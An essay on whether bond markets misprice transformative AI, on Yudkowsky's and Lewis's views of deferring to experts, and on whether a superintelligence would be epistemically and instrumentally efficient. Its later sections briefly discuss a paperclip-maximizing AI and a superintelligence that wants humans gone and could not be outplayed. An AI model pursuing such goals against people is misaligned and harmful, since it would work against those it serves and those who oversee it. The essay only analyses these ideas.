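If interest rates are too low because most investors underestimate AI, an investor can short bonds and profit if rates rise. But a profit made just before extinction leaves no time to spend it, and an investor who makes one just before an age of abundance hardly needs it. Anyone who takes the position earlier must hope to sell it to someone else before then. If no buyer expects to profit in time, informed investors may leave bonds mispriced, which would be an unusual limit to arbitrage because it arises from the very event they predicted.

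Chow and colleagues replied that the trader can profit before transformative AI arrives if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. They argued that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason must believe both that AI will become catastrophically powerful almost overnight and that markets are very bad at anticipating it.

The reply is right about what the trader needs, but other investors could take a long time to agree. Commenters on the post disagreed about how many investors had considered the question. One thought that some had estimates for transformative AI within five or perhaps ten years, but that almost nobody had one for 30 years. Another said that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates with its own money. A trader there who wanted to make this bet seriously would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of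 dollars.

The commenters also argued about COVID-19. Some people on the forum were worried by late January 2020, while US shares began to crash around February 20. Some of those people bought options that paid off when share prices fell. Others defended the market because February 21 was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Either way, early traders had to wait only a few weeks, whereas bond traders with short AI timelines might have to wait years, and few clients would be that patient.

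Losses that arrive just before extinction or abundance also matter little. A short seller should worry most about outcomes in which AI arrives late, or has less effect than expected, and interest rates fall in the meantime. So the "worthless winnings" argument makes the bet less appealing but doesn't show that it is a bad one.

Chow and colleagues also suggested borrowing, which works even if the market never corrects itself. Someone who thinks the world may end before a loan comes due should be willing to borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research. But most people pay more to borrow than the US government does, and a borrower who is wrong about AI must repay the whole loan. A few such borrowers also wouldn't move interest rates much, because rates depend on the saving of millions of people. People with short timelines could therefore benefit from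 a low rate without correcting it.

### The bond trade in numbers

The trade Chow and colleagues described was to short-sell a fund of long-term inflation-linked US bonds with a duration of about 20 years. Duration is the average wait for a bond's payments, weighted by their present value. It is also a rough measure of how much the price falls when yields rise. If yields rise by one percentage point, the fund loses about 20 percent.

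The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.75 percent by Halperin's Mercatus Center interview on March 31, 2026. If the fund's yield rose by the same 1.15 points, the rough loss is 20 × 1.15 = 23 percent. This is somewhat too high, because each further rise in yields reduces a price that has already fallen. For a bond with a single payment in 20 years, the exact loss is

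1 − (1.016 / 1.0275)^20 ≈ 20 percent.

The short seller gains what the bondholders lose, minus the cost of keeping the position open. The short seller must pay the owner of the borrowed shares the income the fund distributes, plus a fee. If the real yield averaged 2.2 percent, that income would total about 7 percent over the three and a quarter years, on top of compensation for inflation. Interest on the cash from the sale would offset part of the cost.

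The trade could also have lost money. If the real yield had fallen from 1.6 to 0.6 percent, the price of the same bond would have risen by about 22 percent, and the short seller would have had to put up more cash or close the position at a loss. The yield had been below 0.6 percent earlier in 2022.

Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in Treasury bonds if rates were three percentage points too low. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a three-point rise would cost them about 12 percent, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of the market's sensitivity to rates came from bonds with over ten years to maturity. These figures are total losses for bondholders, and no single trader could collect more than a small part of them.

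According to Chow and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly that he was, at least for a time, short 30-year government bonds. A short position opened at the end of 2022 and held into 2026 would have made money before costs. But rates rose for several reasons, and AI timelines may have contributed little, so a dissenter could easily have profited from this trade without being right about AI.

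### Buying AI shares instead

Many investors with short timelines preferred AI shares because they expected higher returns. They were also betting that ownership would still matter after transformative AI arrived, a bet that short sellers of bonds may not have to make. Even the broad S&P 500 rose about 80 percent after ChatGPT's release, far more than shorting bonds would have made without borrowed money. Some investors with short timelines also liked cheap 30-year mortgages, which let them borrow at a fixed rate.

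The success of AI stocks doesn't show what investors believe about transformative AI. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who pay high prices for AI stocks because they fear AI. In his main example, a sudden AI breakthrough raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, so that investor consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' share of dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent. Their stocks therefore work much like insurance, paying out most when investors need money.

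If such a breakthrough has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. Adding a 20 percent chance that the breakthrough causes extinction lowers these figures to 20.5 and 12.0, because AI shares can't insure investors against extinction. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and warns that one result is wrong as written, but that result is about whether people would block AI development, not about share prices. The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumed losses, but the model shows how fear of losing income to AI could raise the price of AI shares, just as it could lower bond yields in Maresca's 2026 model.

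Companies' spending is another sign of what people expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the five largest US technology firms are investing so much that they risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi describe the paper as showing that this spending and industry forecasts together imply high but very uncertain economic growth. The estimate reflects the beliefs of managers who have chosen to build AI, while bond yields also depend on savers who may expect to gain very little from it.

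## When can you know better than an institution, and could you know better than a superintelligence?

Someone who disagrees with the bond market about AI is disagreeing with traders who lose money when they are wrong, whereas the people who run most institutions don't lose money for their mistakes. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky recommends deferring almost completely only to the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares, where the case for efficiency is strongest. Firms pay people with physics PhDs large sums to find errors in these prices. He thinks it is much less obvious that bonds as a whole are priced sensibly relative to shares. He argues that errors outside markets can survive for decades even when many people know about them.

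### How known errors survive

Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision may gain nothing by making it well. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose governors got no bonus when the economy grew. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of November 2017, illustrated their incentives with made-up scores. A governor who keeps money tight, the respectable policy, gets 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses. A governor who tries loose money also gets 10 points for a boom but loses 10 for a collapse. If tight money has a 20 percent chance of producing a boom, its expected score is 2 points. Loose money needs a 60 percent chance to match that, so a self-interested governor would reject it even if it doubled the chance of a boom to 40 percent.

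Another cause is that the people who need information can't tell who has it. Some babies with malformed digestive systems must be fed through a vein. According to Yudkowsky, the only fluid US regulators had approved contained the wrong fats, and babies kept dying of liver and brain damage although specialists had known of a cheap remedy for decades. Alexander guessed that of perhaps 10,000 affected parents, a tenth would research the problem, and a tenth of those could distinguish this warning from false alarms about vaccines. That leaves 100 parents, too few to get regulators to act.

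The last group consists of systems that are broken in more than one place. Suppose that academics will take on any project that promises two citations per day of work, and that grantmakers want prestige. Nobody will do a project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige. An altruistic researcher can't find anyone to fund it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher to do it. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone.

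### The Bank of Japan and 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. He isn't an economist, but he had read economics bloggers and decided that some of them, including Scott Sumner, understood the problem better than the Bank did. He thought he couldn't profit from this because investors had already noticed the bad policy and marked down Japanese shares. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP, the economy's output adjusted for inflation, had been trending down but immediately grew by 2.3 percent.

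In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) checked the official figures. Japan's output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but Barnett could see no change in the trend after Kuroda took over. Japan also had no sustained inflation until at least 2022, although the Bank of Japan was aiming for 2 percent. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had offered the case as evidence that he could know better than experts, and had got the facts wrong. He didn't think printing money had been a mistake.

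Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Growth in Japan's working-age population had slowed sharply, which should have slowed the economy too, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Sumner still believed Kuroda's policy had helped, but he thought the figure of trillions was too high. Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year, so a policy that cost 1 percent of output would take twenty years to cost $1 trillion.

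The theory about incentives could still be right, because central bankers can have poor incentives whatever happened to Japanese growth in 2013. But the exchange weakens the claim that a careful amateur can tell which experts are right. Yudkowsky may well have picked the better side, but he seems to have overstated the problem and misread the result, and both mistakes favored his own view.

His other main case concerns his wife, Brienne, who had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried using a lightbox for an hour a day, which didn't work, and a winter trip to Chile, which did. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light, so he put up 130 LED bulbs at home for about $600. He could find no published study of the idea. Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015, and partly in 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer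 lights.

One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But he didn't have to know better than the doctors to justify trying it, because even a 10 percent chance of success was worth $600 when the alternative was to leave the country every winter.

### The case against modesty

Modest epistemology is Yudkowsky's name for the view that you should rarely trust your own reasoning over experts or the average opinion. The main argument for it is that disagreement is symmetric. If you disagree with the Bank of Japan, you might conclude that its economists reason badly. But they could conclude the same about you, so you can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right. On most issues, the software developer Hal Finney went with the majority's opinion unless he had very good reasons not to.

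Yudkowsky answers that you usually know much more than the fact that you disagree. You can look at the arguments, at what each side has predicted correctly, and at whether anyone gains by being right. He thinks modesty requires you to ignore this evidence because a crank could also claim to have it. He gives the example of dreams, in which people often think they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occur in dreams, someone who considered only that statistic would have to accept a one-in-three chance of being asleep right now. A modest atheist has a similar problem, since most people believe in God. To remain an atheist, they must use their own judgment about which majorities count.

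He advises spending most of your time on the question itself and less on who is reliable. He also says the harder a kind of disagreement is, the less often you should expect to succeed at it. An amateur can often pick a side in a dispute between experts, but most people will substantially advance a field at most twice in their lives. He recommends betting so that mistakes hurt enough to teach you something, and he once lost $25 by betting against the discovery of the Higgs boson.

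Alexander called the book a theodicy, an attempt to explain how a good god could have made a world containing evil. Here the god is the invisible hand of the market. The book answers the argument that American health care can't be broken, because if anyone could get rich by fixing it, someone already would have. Alexander accepted Yudkowsky's answer and called the book great, but its attack on modesty disappointed him most.

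Yudkowsky said he would take modesty more seriously if its followers achieved great things. Alexander thought this was the wrong test, because the point of modesty is to avoid disasters. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. He never bought one, because he accepted that nearly everyone else who found the presentations convincing had been wrong. Alexander also knew people who agreed that politics makes everyone biased, but exempted themselves because they got their facts from the news site Vox.

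Yudkowsky's defense is that people who read his book are probably more rational than average and can trust themselves to judge who is reliable. Alexander thought this was probably true of the readers but unsatisfying as a general answer, since people who wrongly trust their own judgment would find it just as convincing.

### Should you just adopt the consensus?

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for much stronger deference than Alexander did. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard each other's arguments. Adam is 80 percent sure a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too, since neither has any reason to think the other is the one making the mistake. The case for averaging gets stronger with more people. If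 their errors are independent and average out to zero, the average of 100 guesses typically has a tenth of the error of a single guess.

Experts' errors are often not independent, however. If each expert's error has a typical size s, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of c, the average of n experts has a typical error of

s × √(c + (1 − c) / n).

With c = 0, 100 experts reduce the error by a factor of ten. With c = 0.25, they only halve it, and adding more experts hardly helps. Bad incentives of the kind Yudkowsky describes would push experts in the same direction, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

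Knowing that experts are biased isn't enough to make an outsider more accurate than they are. Lewis asks anyone who dismisses a group of experts as biased, "How are you better?" Drug companies want studies that favor their products, but such studies are easier to produce when the drug works, so even biased research points roughly toward the truth. An amateur may share the experts' biases and know less. Lewis also looked at people with a reputation for being correct contrarians, and judged that they were right more often than chance would predict but wrong more often than right.

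If everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis notes that index funds raise the same problem, since somebody has to do the research that makes prices accurate. He therefore suggests keeping two probabilities, one for how things look to you and another that accounts for everyone else's views. You can argue publicly for the first while acting on the second. He quotes the economist Sumner, whom Yudkowsky had relied on in disagreeing with the Bank of Japan. Sumner does something like this, arguing for his own theories but saying that a dictator should implement the consensus policy.

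Lewis admits that a strongly modest person should apparently reject strong modesty, because most philosophers who study disagreement do. He can only make an exception for this case. Choosing which experts to follow also takes judgment. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew better.

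The two approaches give different advice on a question like the minimum wage. Lewis cites a poll of 38 economists who were fairly evenly split on whether it reduces employment for low-skilled workers. He advises against holding a confident opinion, and suggests that anyone who thinks they have a decisive argument show it to economists and see whether they change their minds. Yudkowsky advises following the debate, noticing whose predictions come true, and picking a side if one seems clearly stronger. The choice of approach hardly matters for something as cheap and reversible as buying light bulbs. Lewis's rule is safer for judging a central bank's policy, where a confident mistake affects millions of people, and Yudkowsky's own record on Japan is a reason to follow it.

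### Two kinds of efficiency

Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes a similar relationship between people and a superintelligence. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in a domain if you can't predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. An agent that is efficient in both ways, in every domain and relative to all of humanity, is almost surely superintelligent.

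A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10 percent too high. If you could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would already have lowered its estimate. Arbital compares this with the short-term prices of heavily traded shares.

The standard example of instrumental efficiency is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will follow strategy X, which should yield a million paperclips, and you think of a strategy Y that should yield two million. You can conclude that the AI won't choose X, or that Y has a flaw you missed, or that X is better than it looks. But the AI won't necessarily choose Y, because it may have found something better. This reasoning is a useful answer to stories in which a brilliant machine makes a mistake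 that any viewer could spot.

Markets offer no precedent for this second kind of efficiency, because prices don't choose strategies. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million on trading and get a nuclear reactor design that no engineer can improve. Arbital uses the example of a chess program instead. If the program makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should assume the move is good. A grandmaster with hours to think might find a real mistake, so the same program can be efficient relative to one person and not another.

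Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* rejects the claim, sometimes made, that corporations are already superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom investors had considered a mistake for years. Those investors could price the mistake into the shares but couldn't profit by correcting it, much like investors who disliked Japan's monetary policy. The market can therefore price a badly run company efficiently. The article also says that companies themselves aren't epistemically efficient, except perhaps the very few that run large, well-funded internal prediction markets, and then only in limited domains.

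A commenter on Arbital objected that hardly any argument about AI safety needs a property as strong as efficiency. AI could become dangerous or economically important while it was still worse than people at some things, and overtaking them at the last of those things wouldn't change the safety problem in any special way. If anything, the commenter thought, assuming that an AI is better at everything makes the problem easier. The reply conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusions require much less, but defended the concept as a quick way to reject predictions that a very capable AI will do something obviously foolish, and to distinguish such an AI from a corporation. Both points are reasonable, because efficiency can rule out a particular story about how an AI will fail, even though an AI can be dangerous without it.

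### Is every superintelligence efficient?

Another commenter offered a short proof that people can't predict the errors in a superintelligence's estimates. The commenter assumed that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own estimates. If a person could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

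The argument works if the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows and draws the right conclusions from it. Let A be the AI's information and H the person's. If A includes all of H, and the AI's estimate of some quantity X is E(X | A), then

E(X − E(X | A) | H) = 0.

This has the same form as Fama's condition for an efficient market, and private information is a problem for both. If you toss a coin and look at it without showing the AI, the AI's best estimate is a 50 percent chance of heads. You know which way that estimate is wrong, and the AI couldn't correct it, however intelligent it was, unless it found some way to learn what you saw. Company insiders can beat the market for the same reason.

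The proof also assumes that whoever is better at a task is better at it every time. A grandmaster is better than you at finding the grandmaster's own mistakes, but could still overlook one that you notice. And an AI might know a lot about the world but be poor at judging its own reliability. We could define superintelligence to exclude these possibilities, but we would then learn little from the proof about whether any AI that people build will be efficient.

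In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the market analogy in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example this time is aliens with vastly better science estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. They emphasize that efficiency requires a large gap in ability. A slightly better chess player will usually beat you but still make some blunders that you correctly recognize. If the former world champion Magnus Carlsen seems to blunder, however, you should doubt your own analysis. Carlsen himself is not efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish.

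Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people shouldn't expect to find a winning move against a superintelligence that wants them gone. That conclusion depends on both the superintelligence's efficiency and how much it could do from its starting position. An instrumentally efficient agent makes the most of its options, but they may be poor. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people. He would lose, though, if he gave up enough pieces.

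### Equal accuracy is not enough

Forecasting contests can compare AI with people on questions about the real world. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

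A forecaster can be as accurate as people without being epistemically efficient relative to them. Suppose the bots predict that a film will earn $60 million and the professionals predict $80 million. If their errors are independent and typically the same size, and you know nothing else about the film, your best estimate is $70 million, so you would expect the bots' forecast to be $10 million too low.

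The bots could even be clearly better than the professionals and still fail the test. If the bots' errors were typically half the size of the professionals', the best estimate would give the professionals' forecast a weight of one fifth and come to $64 million. The bots would be epistemically efficient only if the best weight on the professionals' forecast were zero. A tie in the average scores can't show whether it is zero, but checking whether adding the professionals' forecasts to the bots' makes the result more accurate could.
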